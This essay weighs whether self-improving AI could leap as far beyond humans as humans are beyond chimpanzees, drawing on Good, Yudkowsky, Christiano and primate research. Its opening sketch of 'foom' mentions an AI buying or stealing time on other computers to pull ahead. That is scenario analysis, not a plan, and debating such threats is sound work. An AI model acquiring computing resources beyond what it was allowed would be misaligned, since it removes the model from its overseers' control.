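# Would AI that improves its own code leap as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees?

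## What is the question, and who raised it?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves AI systems, including itself, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. People have argued since the 1960s about how far and how quickly this could go, and they often frame the argument with a comparison from biology. Humans and chimpanzees have similar genomes and similarly built brains, yet only humans do arithmetic, write books and run power grids. The question is whether an AI that rewrites its own code, or builds its own replacements, would end up as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees.

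Forecasts of AI depend heavily on the answer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky sketched three futures that differ in how much new ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. If the returns fall off fast, the result is a "fizzle". Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but each tenfold increase in the number of copies would add only the same fixed amount of work, so hardly anyone would pay for millions of them. If the returns are slightly better than break-even, AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and economic growth speeds up, but people still have some chance to react. Yudkowsky associates this picture with the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted a world economy that doubles every one to twelve months. If the returns are high, the result is "foom", in which a single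 system could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other computers, and pull far ahead before anyone had built a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky uses the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, to illustrate how much a small difference in returns can matter. Each neutron in the pile produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had yielded 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The comparison shows that a forecaster needs to know both how much each round of a system's self-improvement returns and how long the return takes to arrive. It proves nothing about AI, and Yudkowsky himself says that uranium isn't intelligent.

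How large a leap to expect is a narrower question than how dangerous AI is, since AI could be dangerous even with a small leap or none. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that systems well short of general superiority over humans can become hard to control when people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

### Some terms

People use the phrase "AI that improves itself" for several different processes, and evidence about one often has little bearing on another. In self-modification, a system changes its own code or its own weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training). A system can also help design or train a new system, called its successor, without changing itself. A generation is one full step from an AI system to its improved version or its successor.

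Either route is recursive only if the improved system is better at making the next improvement. A program that speeds up its own file-reading routine has modified itself, but if it is no better at finding further improvements, the process ends there. Engineers who let a model write half the code for its successor are doing AI-assisted research, which becomes recursive once the new model is better at that work than the old one was. Even then, the effect may stay small as long as people do the slowest part of the job. Sienicki and Sienicki also put AI-assisted AI research and recursive self-improvement under separate headings.

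An intelligence explosion is self-improvement in which each gain comes faster than the last. If an AI's ability doubles every twelve months, three doublings take three years. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the second six and the third three, all three take 21 months, and further doublings follow in weeks if the pattern continues.

That describes how fast AI would improve, whereas the human-chimpanzee gap is the size of the difference in what the two species can do. An explosion might stop after three quick doublings and leave a system that is very good but not that far beyond humans. Steady growth without acceleration might cross a gap of that size if it went on long enough. The gap is also a rough measure, because no agreed scale covers chimpanzees, humans and anything more capable, and a higher score on a programming test can't be converted into a fraction of the gap.

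### Good's argument

The case for an intelligence explosion goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better one, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left humans far behind. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and he declined to guess what principles they would use.

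The argument leaves two gaps. First, it starts from a machine that already far surpasses every human, so it doesn't establish whether an AI at roughly human level would get that far by its own efforts. Second, the word "unquestionably" is justified only if a further premise about the size of the gains holds. A machine that is better than its designers at design will produce one better machine, but the process continues at full strength only if each gain in ability leads to a comparable gain in the next machine. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls this the proportionality thesis: within some class of systems, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

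If the thesis fails, every machine can improve on its predecessor, as Good said it would, and the series can still level off. For example, if the first machine exceeds its designers by 10 units on some scale and each later gain is half the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never reaches 20. Yudkowsky, who believes in the intelligence explosion, accepts that the size of the returns is an open problem.

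### The exchange of November 2010

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the subject at length in a series of blog posts from late 2008. Two years later, on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, rwallace (2010) argued against "foom", a rapid leap in capability through self-improvement. In *The Curve of Capability*, rwallace proposed a general rule that "each doubling tends to bring about the same increase in capability." In the opening example, adding half a megabyte of memory to an Amiga in the late 1980s and 2,048 megabytes to a Dell some twenty years later had felt about equally useful. The second upgrade was four thousand times larger, but both doubled the computer's memory. Similarly, a second day's work on a program makes a visible difference, but a 366th does not. Other examples included chess and Go programs, rockets, and animal brains from worms to vertebrates.

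By this rule, human evolution should have achieved little. Our ancestors' brains grew about threefold in five or six million years, which is less than two doublings, yet the result was a species with language and mathematics. This was the one great exception, rwallace argued, because chimpanzees lacked a single faculty in an otherwise highly developed brain, and rwallace saw no comparable gap for AI to fill.

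One reader noted that "the same increase" in the rule could mean a fixed amount or a fixed percentage. If capability starts at 1 and resources double ten times, capability reaches 11 if each doubling adds 1, but 1,024 if each doubling of resources also doubles capability. In reply, rwallace said the percentage reading was the right one. Under the rule, progress could be exponential, as it had been in chip design, but no faster. That excluded, for example, growth in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

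Another reader complained that the essay had skipped over recursive self-improvement. In reply, rwallace said that it already existed, since each generation of computers did more of the work of designing the next, and that the result had been steady exponential growth with no explosion. Someone objected that the loop still ran through human brains, which nobody was upgrading. The objection is fair, because in 2010 machines were helping people design better chips, and the pace of that work is weak evidence of how fast machines would improve themselves without people.

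Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about feedback in the comments under *The Curve of Capability*. He said that better intelligence is better at creating still better intelligence, and that the essay didn't account for this. On the exception, he argued that natural selection had started with a complete, working animal, added a small percentage of complexity and four times the computing power (rwallace had said three), and got an enormous jump in ability. He said nothing supported the claim that this was the only such jump "except the bare assertion itself", and suggested there might be others, "such as, oh, say, self-modification of code."

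rwallace answered that programs had been modifying their own code for decades. That was true, but Yudkowsky presumably meant a program that gets better at modifying itself. Yudkowsky had qualified his own suggestion with "perhaps" and given no argument for it. A commenter called XiXiDu objected that a second leap was as unproven as the claim that the human leap was the only one.

In a follow-up note, XiXiDu predicted, contrary to Yudkowsky, that self-modification would not necessarily produce a leap like the one between chimpanzees and humans. XiXiDu added that it might not even be workable, because a system would need self-knowledge that takes more resources than any intelligence has. This would fit the original essay, according to which the next step, where an existing AI creates an improved one, would take a doubling of resources.

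XiXiDu presented all this as an unproven prediction. The stated purpose was to cancel out another unproven prediction, so that an uninformed bystander could draw no conclusion. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, objected that the predictions don't cancel, because neither was convincing in the first place. Nesov seems right, since two unsupported assertions give a reader no reason to change their estimate, let alone to set it at fifty-fifty. The note does provide a short list of things that might keep self-modification from producing a second leap.

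### Three claims to test

XiXiDu's note runs three claims together, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

The most modest claim is that self-modification need not produce a leap as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans. This is nearly impossible to deny, since a single program that rewrites itself and stays mediocre would prove it. The open question is whether such a leap is likely, or even possible. Yudkowsky's evidence was the human leap, so one test is whether that leap shows that AI could make another. Two other tests, which don't depend on evolution, are what self-improving systems have achieved so far and how far beyond humans it is possible to go.

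The claim about self-knowledge is much stronger. Self-knowledge here means a system's usable information about its own structure and behaviour, which ranges from a copy of its code to a prediction of what it will do. If improvement required more of this than any system could obtain, recursive self-improvement by self-modification would never start, whatever the returns. Elsewhere in the thread, XiXiDu asked whether an intelligence can simulate itself, and whether it would have to prove that an improved version was safe before building it. Another worry was circularity. If checking each change takes extra resources, an AI can't get them from self-improvement it hasn't yet achieved. One reader asked in response why the AI should have no access to outside resources. The claim raises two separate questions, which are how many resources a program would need for complete self-knowledge and how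 much self-knowledge self-improvement requires. If partial self-knowledge were enough, the resources needed for complete self-knowledge would matter little.

XiXiDu took the remaining claim, that the next step will require a doubling of resources, from rwallace. It is somewhat at odds with the claim about self-knowledge. If the step requires more self-knowledge than any intelligence can ever have, doubling resources won't make it possible, and if doubling is enough, the step is feasible. Perhaps the claim was meant to say that an AI can't take the step with its current resources and must first double them. The two claims would then be consistent, but the obstacle would be much smaller.

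Records of computing power, research effort and performance can help to show whether each generation of AI really takes twice the resources of the last. In the thread, rwallace named the observation that would refute this rule: sustained faster-than-exponential improvement in a field where better tools already help to make better tools, such as programming or chip design. Even if the rule holds, an AI that more than doubles its resources with each generation could still meet the requirement, and could reach each new generation sooner than the last. So a further question is whether self-improvement can increase an AI's resources faster than the requirement grows.

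## What separates humans from chimpanzees?

rwallace and Yudkowsky disagreed about why a modest change to the brain had such a large effect, but both assumed that the change was modest. Biologists have measured it in several ways, and its size depends a good deal on what they count. It also took a long time. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, estimate that the human and chimpanzee lines separated between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. Chimpanzees have evolved since then too, so only some of today's differences come from changes in our own ancestors.

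### Brains

A human brain has a volume of roughly 1,300 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 400, a ratio of a little over three. The ratio for neurons is probably smaller. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons on average, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and about 16 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, planning and language. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* gives six to seven billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees. Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016), in *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, counted 3.7 billion in half of one animal's cortex, which implies about 7.4 billion in the whole. Humans therefore have roughly 2.2 to 2.7 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.

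That range is less precise than it looks. Three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, and in each study some people had at least twice as many as others. If those counts are right, two people can differ by nearly as much as an average person and a chimpanzee. Yet people with low counts don't think like chimpanzees, so the number of neurons can't be the whole explanation.

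The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has argued for years that the human brain is less special than people suppose. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), she described it as a primate brain scaled up linearly. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* supports this with evidence that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons, and that its cortex has the expected volumes of grey matter (mostly cell bodies) and white matter (the long connections). The human brain is unusual in its total number of neurons, which no other primate matches.

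The location of the neurons also matters. The African elephant's brain is about three times the size of ours and has 257 billion neurons, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That leaves about six billion in the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

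The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, used to be the leading candidate for a part of the brain that sets humans apart. Old figures, repeated in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, put it at nearly 30% of the neocortex (most of the cortex) in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. More recent counts don't support the idea that it expanded disproportionately in humans. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region has about 8% of the cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

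Evolution seems to have enlarged the human brain mainly by letting it grow for longer. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the high growth rate of the fetal brain continues into early infancy in humans, and changes in the activity of a few regulatory genes were enough to cause this. So far, this fits Yudkowsky's picture of natural selection enlarging a working design with a few adjustments.

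### Genomes

The claim that humans and chimpanzees share 98 or 99% of their DNA is based on the stretches that have a clear counterpart in both genomes. Researchers line up these stretches and count the letters that differ. The first chimpanzee genome paper, in 2005, compared 2.4 billion letters and found a difference of 1.23%. *MUMmer4*, which describes a program for aligning genomes, reports 1.93% over 2.78 billion letters, partly because more of each genome was available to compare. In Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, the geneticist David Haussler likens the comparison to reading a very long novel beside a slightly edited version.

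The method leaves out DNA that has no clear counterpart in the other species' genome. In the complete genomes that Yoo and colleagues published in 2025, between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with another species' genome or didn't match it one-to-one. The highest figures came from comparisons between humans and gorillas. The widely quoted figure for humans and chimpanzees is about 15%.

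The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025), which criticises creationists for their use of the 15% figure, explains why geneticists usually count a gap as a single difference. If a mobile piece of DNA copies itself into a chromosome and adds 5,000 letters, that is one event, but a letter-by-letter count makes it 5,000 differences. Such mobile pieces make up about 45% of the human genome, and more than 90% of them have no function. The 15% figure is also a poor guide to what an animal can do, since Yoo and colleagues found that 13.8% of one copy of the gorilla genome failed to align with another copy from the same species.

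The small figure can also be misleading, because a difference of 1.23% over 2.4 billion letters is about 30 million single-letter changes. Most of them probably do nothing, and nobody knows how many contributed to human abilities. Yoo and colleagues list some candidate genes, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*, which exist only in humans and which researchers associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex. Neither percentage measures how much evolution had to change to get from an ape's mind to a human one.

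### Tests of ability

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but had no schooling. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or choosing the larger of two quantities. The other six were social, such as copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture or working out what someone was trying to do. The researchers wanted to know whether humans are simply more intelligent in general. If so, the children should have led by a similar margin on both the physical and the social tasks.

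| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Chimpanzees and children had equal averages on the physical tasks but differed on individual ones. Chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to pull in a reward (74% against 23%), though each participant had only one try, and slightly better at adding quantities. Children were better at using a noise to infer where a reward was (85% against 61%) and at judging which tools would work. They also did better on five of the six social tasks. The exception was pointing at a cup to get a hidden reward, where all three species did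 about equally well.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a specialised set of skills for learning from other people, and they found no support for a general advantage. But they conceded that the children's lead in most of the causality tasks could also mean that humans are better at understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts.

The experiment has limits. People designed and administered the tasks, although the researchers found no evidence from earlier work that apes do better with a partner of their own species. The experiment also compared toddlers with chimpanzees whose average age was ten. Equal scores at those ages show only where children start. Human adults would presumably have done far better than the apes on both halves of the test.

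Later results with other animals raise a further doubt about what the tie between chimpanzees and toddlers shows. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. A macaque has only about 6.4 billion neurons in its brain. If the test hardly distinguishes macaques from chimpanzees, the tie is weak evidence that extra neurons bring no general benefit. The children's lead in social learning is harder to dismiss because it was so large.

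### What apes can do after all

Chimpanzees have shown more social understanding in other studies than their scores on that set of tests suggest. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked in anticipation at the place where someone wrongly believed an object to be, even though the chimpanzees knew it was gone. Wild chimpanzees direct information to group members who lack it. They also seem to plan, building their night nests in the direction of the next morning's feeding tree.

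Research since 2024 has narrowed the gap further. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos, close relatives of chimpanzees, combine calls so that one modifies the meaning of another, which many linguists had thought was unique to human language. Chimpanzees also show a simple form of reasoning about evidence. In a study Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported the same year, chimpanzees choosing between two boxes changed their minds when they got stronger evidence about where the food was, and tended to keep their choice when the new evidence was weaker.

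Culture also seems less exclusive to humans than it once did. In a study published in 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a puzzle box that required three steps, and none of them solved it in three months. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and 14 others learned the skill. The same year, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared genetic and behavioural records from wild populations. They found the most complex sets of tools where populations had exchanged migrants, as expected if chimpanzees sometimes build on borrowed techniques.

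These studies make it hard to name an ability that humans have and apes lack altogether. The difference in scale is still large, since combining two calls is much simpler than forming a sentence, let alone writing a textbook. rwallace's explanation that the leap came from filling in one missing faculty now looks too simple, because apes have at least the beginnings of several likely candidates.

### Rival explanations

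The simplest explanation is that more neurons make a better thinker, with dramatic improvement past some point. Humans have the most cortical neurons of any primate. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a total of 12 to 16 billion for humans, compared with 6 to 11 billion for large-brained animals such as whales and elephants. The fossil record fits this explanation less well. *Homo erectus*, an early human species, had a brain around twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but Herrmann and colleagues note few signs of elaborate cultural differences between its groups one to two million years ago. Modern humans lived for most of their history without farming or writing, though their brains were about as large as ours.

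Better wiring is another possibility. Semendeferi et al. (2011), in *Spatial organization of neurons*, compared the spacing of minicolumns, the narrow vertical strings of neurons that make up the cortex. They found differences between humans and apes at the very front of the brain, and concluded that human evolution probably gave neurons in the frontal lobe more room for connections. But a survey of 25 primate species found that the density of synapses, the contact points between neurons, varied less than twofold and didn't depend on brain mass. Wiring may well matter, but the evidence is anatomical and doesn't yet explain how wider spacing would lead to abilities such as algebra.

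Language is an obvious candidate, since every human society has it and no ape society does. With language, a parent can explain a danger that isn't present, and a group can plan next month's hunt. But children have to learn a language from other people, so language may depend on social skills that came before it. Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who worked on the 2007 experiment, takes roughly this view. In Scientific American's *What Makes Humans Different Than Any Other Species*, he says that language is too complicated to have "evolved like the opposable thumb". The children in the experiment could already talk, so their lead in social skills could be partly a result of language as well as a precondition for it.

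Tomasello and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich both put most weight on cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it. In a simple model, each generation invents ten useful techniques and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If it passes on half, the total levels off at 20 techniques. If it passes on 90%, the total levels off at 100, and at 99% it levels off at 1,000. Passing on 99% instead of 90% could therefore give a species ten times as many techniques, even if its inventors are no cleverer.

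This explanation would predict the gap in social learning scores. A study of zoo orangutans also gives it some support. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. The proposed reason is that animals with more chances to learn from each other come under stronger selection for learning in general. A single pair of species can't establish that, since the two may differ for other reasons.

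Cumulative culture also explains the timing of these differences better than rival explanations do. Most of what now separates people from chimpanzees, including arithmetic, books and power grids, appeared within the last ten thousand years, far too quickly for a major change in the brain to have caused it. But MacLean (2016) points out that explaining how culture transformed human thinking is different from explaining how humans became so cultural in the first place. Something in our ancestors' brains must have let them copy one another well enough for culture to accumulate.

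The explanations therefore overlap. Extra neurons could have improved learning, better learning would have made language and teaching more useful, and useful knowledge would have favoured still better learners. Food also matters, because the brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors escaped an energy limit that still restricts other apes, plausibly through cooking, which is itself part of culture. No experiment has separated these causes, and I'd be surprised if any one of them were sufficient.

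### One person alone

If culture explains most of the cognitive gap between humans and chimpanzees, a human raised without it should have unimpressive cognitive skills. Herrmann and colleagues say that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human cognitive skills. MacLean quotes a similar judgement, that such a child's skills would differ from those of other great apes "perhaps a little, but not very much". Nobody can ethically run the experiment, so this remains a prediction, though it fits the finding that toddlers and chimpanzees perform about equally on tasks involving the physical world. A toddler understands quantity about as well as a chimpanzee does, and learns numerals from other people through years of instruction.

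Adults without the right knowledge are in much the same position. Henrich describes how Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia in 1860 and 1861 and starved on the way back, in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate the same local fern, nardoo, but without the full preparation that makes it safe. Their human brains, language and European education did not replace what the local people had learned over many generations. Similarly, an engineer alone on an island could not build a power station, because the work requires mines, factories and thousands of people who each know a small part of the process.

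The brain still limits what an animal can gain from culture. The apes in the 2007 experiment scored only 7 to 10% on social learning, even though they had grown up in close contact with human caregivers. The gap between humans and chimpanzees thus lies mostly in what each species has accumulated, which depends on a smaller difference in what one individual can learn from another.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

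Someone who predicts a jump in AI comparable to the one from chimpanzees to humans could mean at least three things.

A leap that large could mean a new kind of ability. Humans can follow a proof or draft a law, and a chimpanzee couldn't learn to do either, however much time and patience went into it. A comparable AI would do things that humans couldn't learn or even follow, however long they had and however many worked together. Doing human work faster wouldn't count. This is the most demanding meaning and the hardest to test, because in the ape studies, apparent differences in kind often turn out to be differences of degree.

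A leap as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans could mean an equal advantage in power. There are at most about 300,000 chimpanzees in the wild and more than eight billion people, and people decide whether the forests where chimpanzees live remain standing. But an unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee. Human power comes from numbers, tools and organisation, so an AI could in principle gain a similar advantage through speed, copying and coordination, without having any kind of ability that humans lack.

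The comparison could also mean an equally large gain from an equally small change. Yudkowsky's remark about a small percentage of added complexity relies on this meaning, and the measurements matter most for it. The change included two or three times as many cortical neurons, a brain that grows for longer, and an unknown number of important differences among some 30 million altered DNA letters. The gain was enormous, but much of it came hundreds of thousands of years later, as people accumulated knowledge. Anyone who uses the human leap to estimate how much a small change can achieve has to decide whether to count those years of learning as part of the change or the gain.

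## Does the human leap show that AI could make another?

A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced an enormous gain in ability, and Yudkowsky thinks a better designer might produce another. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, he treated the human leap as only weak evidence that general intelligence has a critical threshold. He noted that our ancestors had millions of years after the split from chimpanzees to build up complex adaptations, so the leap could be the sum of many steps rather than the effect of one last piece. He made a fuller case in his 2013 paper.

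### The argument in steps

In outline, Yudkowsky reasons as follows:

1. Within a few million years, evolution turned the brain of an ape-like ancestor into a human brain. It grew three- or fourfold, and its algorithms improved.
2. The gain in ability was vast, and there is no sign that each improvement was much harder to reach than the last. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ancestor.
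3. Evolution did this without understanding anything. It tries random mutations and new combinations of genes, and keeps whatever helps animals leave more descendants.
4. A designer that understands minds can look ahead, so it should get more out of the same search.
5. The human brain is probably far from the best possible design. Most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and there is no known reason why improvement should become much harder just above the human level.
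6. An AI that is good enough at designing minds could therefore make large gains of its own. Each gain would also make it a better designer, so the next should come sooner.

Yudkowsky calls the comparison of intervals in step 2 "incredibly oversimplified". He also says of the last step that an AI can keep improving itself only if its own improvements are significant compared with what evolution achieved over very long periods. Below that level it gets stuck without outside help, as he said all AIs did in 2013. The human leap may show that a large improvement in intelligence was possible, but it doesn't show how clever a designer has to be to find another.

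Our existence proves that the human leap was possible, but it is weak evidence that a blind search finds such leaps easily. Even if the leap took extraordinary luck, we would still observe that it happened, because planets where intelligence never evolved have no observers. Yudkowsky lists this effect among the biases to correct for.

### What the growth of the brain shows

Yudkowsky draws his conclusion from how bodies use energy. It is more careful than reading the fossil record as a scaling law, in which a given increase in brain size produces a given increase in intelligence.

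The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which could instead go to the immune system or the muscles. In a species near equilibrium, an extra unit of energy should add about the same amount to reproductive success wherever it goes, since otherwise natural selection would shift energy to where it adds more. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere.

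Yudkowsky infers from the growth of our ancestors' brains that better algorithms had made extra brain tissue more useful for survival and reproduction, so natural selection favored larger brains. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes more efficient, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total.

This is a claim about descendants, and only indirectly about ability. For a bigger brain to lead to more descendants, it has to make an animal think better, and better thinking has to lead to more surviving offspring. The fossil record shows only the combined result of these two steps. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme intelligence, had only one child. Yudkowsky accepts that the record provides very little evidence about how ability would grow if a brain got larger and its algorithms stayed the same.

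The record of human evolution is evidence against one pessimistic model, in which even steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware, because our ancestors didn't need brains a hundred times larger to become human. But their brains' algorithms were improving too, so the returns to hardware alone could still have been poor.

The fitness return on larger brains also seems to have levelled off later. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Difficult births limit the size of a baby's head, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived. Yudkowsky concludes that very recent evolution has not selected strongly for larger brains. Larger brains may have stopped improving thought, or better thought may have stopped leading to more children. Only the first would be a reason to doubt that a larger AI would think better.

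### The lopsided chimpanzee

rwallace's explanation of the human leap, that it filled in one missing faculty, left no room for a repeat. The faculty was symbolic thought. A chimpanzee sees, moves and handles social life with great skill, but it is worse at parsing a sentence than the text adventure games of the 1980s. AI has no such hole, according to rwallace, because researchers have worked on every promising ability. They could create one only by neglecting a key area for a long time and then suddenly filling it.

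rwallace added that species can't borrow one another's inventions. Dolphins couldn't copy symbolic thought from apes, but engineers copy from each other all the time. Even if one laboratory did find a missing piece, others would soon have it. This is a good reason to doubt that a single group would stay far ahead. It has no bearing on how far AI as a whole could get ahead of people.

If a chimpanzee is a complete animal, as Yudkowsky answers, then someone studying apes before humans existed would have had no reason to list symbolic thought as missing. People may likewise be unable to see what they lack. That answers rwallace's claim that the human case was special, but it doesn't give an example of something humans lack that would matter as much.

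The ape studies described earlier are evidence against rwallace's idea of a single missing faculty. But they also make it seem less likely that humans leapt ahead by crossing a single threshold, which weakens the most dramatic version of Yudkowsky's argument.

AI may be more lopsided than rwallace allowed. One reader pointed out in 2010 that computers were already superb at some things but lacked general intelligence, the same condition that rwallace thought had produced the human leap. Yudkowsky made a similar observation in a debate about how suddenly AI would advance (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He said the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero had "a weirdly shallow kind of generality", covering a wide range of problems without being as deeply general as a chimpanzee. On rwallace's theory, adding the missing depth to such a system could cause a jump. Much of that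 jump might only bring AI up to the human level where it had been weak, but the AI would keep its advantages in speed and memory.

### What evolution was selecting for

In his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), AI researcher Paul Christiano offered another reason not to expect AI to repeat the human leap. Evolution was selecting chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Abilities that aren't being selected for can change abruptly when a small alteration happens to improve them. AI developers do select for useful ability, so they should adopt simple improvements as these become available, and progress should be smoother.

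The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates this in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* with a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had cared about profit all along would not have had such a jump.

Christiano also put a limit on how much anyone can learn from the human example. Suppose that someone who had never heard of humans gave his explanation a 50% chance of being true. The leap would then be at least 50% likely if intelligence has no special thresholds, and at most 100% likely if it does, so learning that it happened can at most double the odds in favour of thresholds, for example from even odds to 2 to 1. If the explanation started with only a 10% chance, the odds could rise tenfold. Yudkowsky replied that theories devised to excuse a few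 awkward facts often deserve a low starting probability. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the explanation's starting probability, which neither of them can measure.

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky granted that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it. But he called the rest of Christiano's case an argument from ignorance, because knowing that the circumstances differ isn't enough to predict the new result. He argued that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, added a limited number of genes to an ape and produced an animal that could master many new fields at once. Designs with that property must therefore exist, and AI developers might come across one. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans, but nowhere near 10% of our effect on the world.

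He is right that such designs exist, at least between the ape level and the human level. That doesn't show that developers will reach one suddenly. Language models became useful for work such as programming well before any of them could do everything a skilled person can. This fits Christiano's account better than it fits a long period of useless chimpanzee-like systems followed by a leap.

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, divided Christiano's reply into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture all along. The second is that people will continually select for whatever makes AI more capable. Ngo gave the first a 50% chance of being true and the second 30%. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 15%, and a commenter asked why Ngo had not moved much further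 towards Yudkowsky's view. Ngo answered that after so many rounds of argument and rebuttal, he was no longer confident that these were the right questions.

Ngo argues that culture may be of little use to an animal until it can copy skills accurately. If each attempt to pass on a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the chain breaks after about ten attempts on average, compared with about twenty at 95%. A small gain in accuracy could therefore have a large effect even if evolution had been selecting for culture from the start. Ngo also expects AI developers to spend long periods looking in the wrong direction. Computing power would build up in the meantime, so a late discovery could have a sudden effect.

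The 30% figure depends on strict wording, since Ngo asks whether people will pursue *all* simple yet powerful changes. Christiano's argument can still hold if people miss a few, provided they aren't the important ones. One commenter also thought Ngo had blurred the difference between searching badly and searching for something else. A physics student who later takes up abstract algebra may learn it unusually fast because of years of related practice. This would look like a leap to anyone who measured only algebra, even though the student had progressed steadily in physics.

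The dispute is mostly about speed. Christiano predicts that the world economy will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expects AI that develops better AI to lead to runaway growth. Alexander reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. If Christiano is right, people will see more intermediate systems first, but the eventual gap between AI and humans could be just as large.

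### Culture as a gain AI already has

Another objection is that the human leap depended on something AI can't gain a second time. Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that humans rose suddenly for reasons specific to evolution. The most likely reason is cumulative culture, which let knowledge build up far faster than genes could change.

Language models learn from text that contains much of what people have discovered over thousands of years, and developers can copy a trained model exactly. An AI therefore starts with the accumulated knowledge that accounts for most of the difference between people and chimpanzees. Improving the AI won't repeat the gain that humans made by building up that knowledge.

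Yudkowsky anticipated this objection in 2013, before language models of this kind existed. He suggested that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold of communication. Speech is slow and teaching takes years, whereas AIs might transfer complete skills to one another and make thousands of copies of their best thinker. He then considered the reply that going from no sharing to 1% might be worth far more than going from 1% to 99%. He answered that the printing press arrived long after speech and writing, yet the gains that followed it seemed larger than the gains from either.

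In the simple model of culture in the last section, knowledge levelled off because each generation lost some of it. If AIs passed on everything, knowledge would have no ceiling, but at ten new techniques per generation they would still need 100 generations to reach 1,000. Perfect copying therefore helps most when there are also many more inventors, or when each of them works faster. AI could provide both, so culture may offer further gains even though the first and most dramatic gain has already happened.

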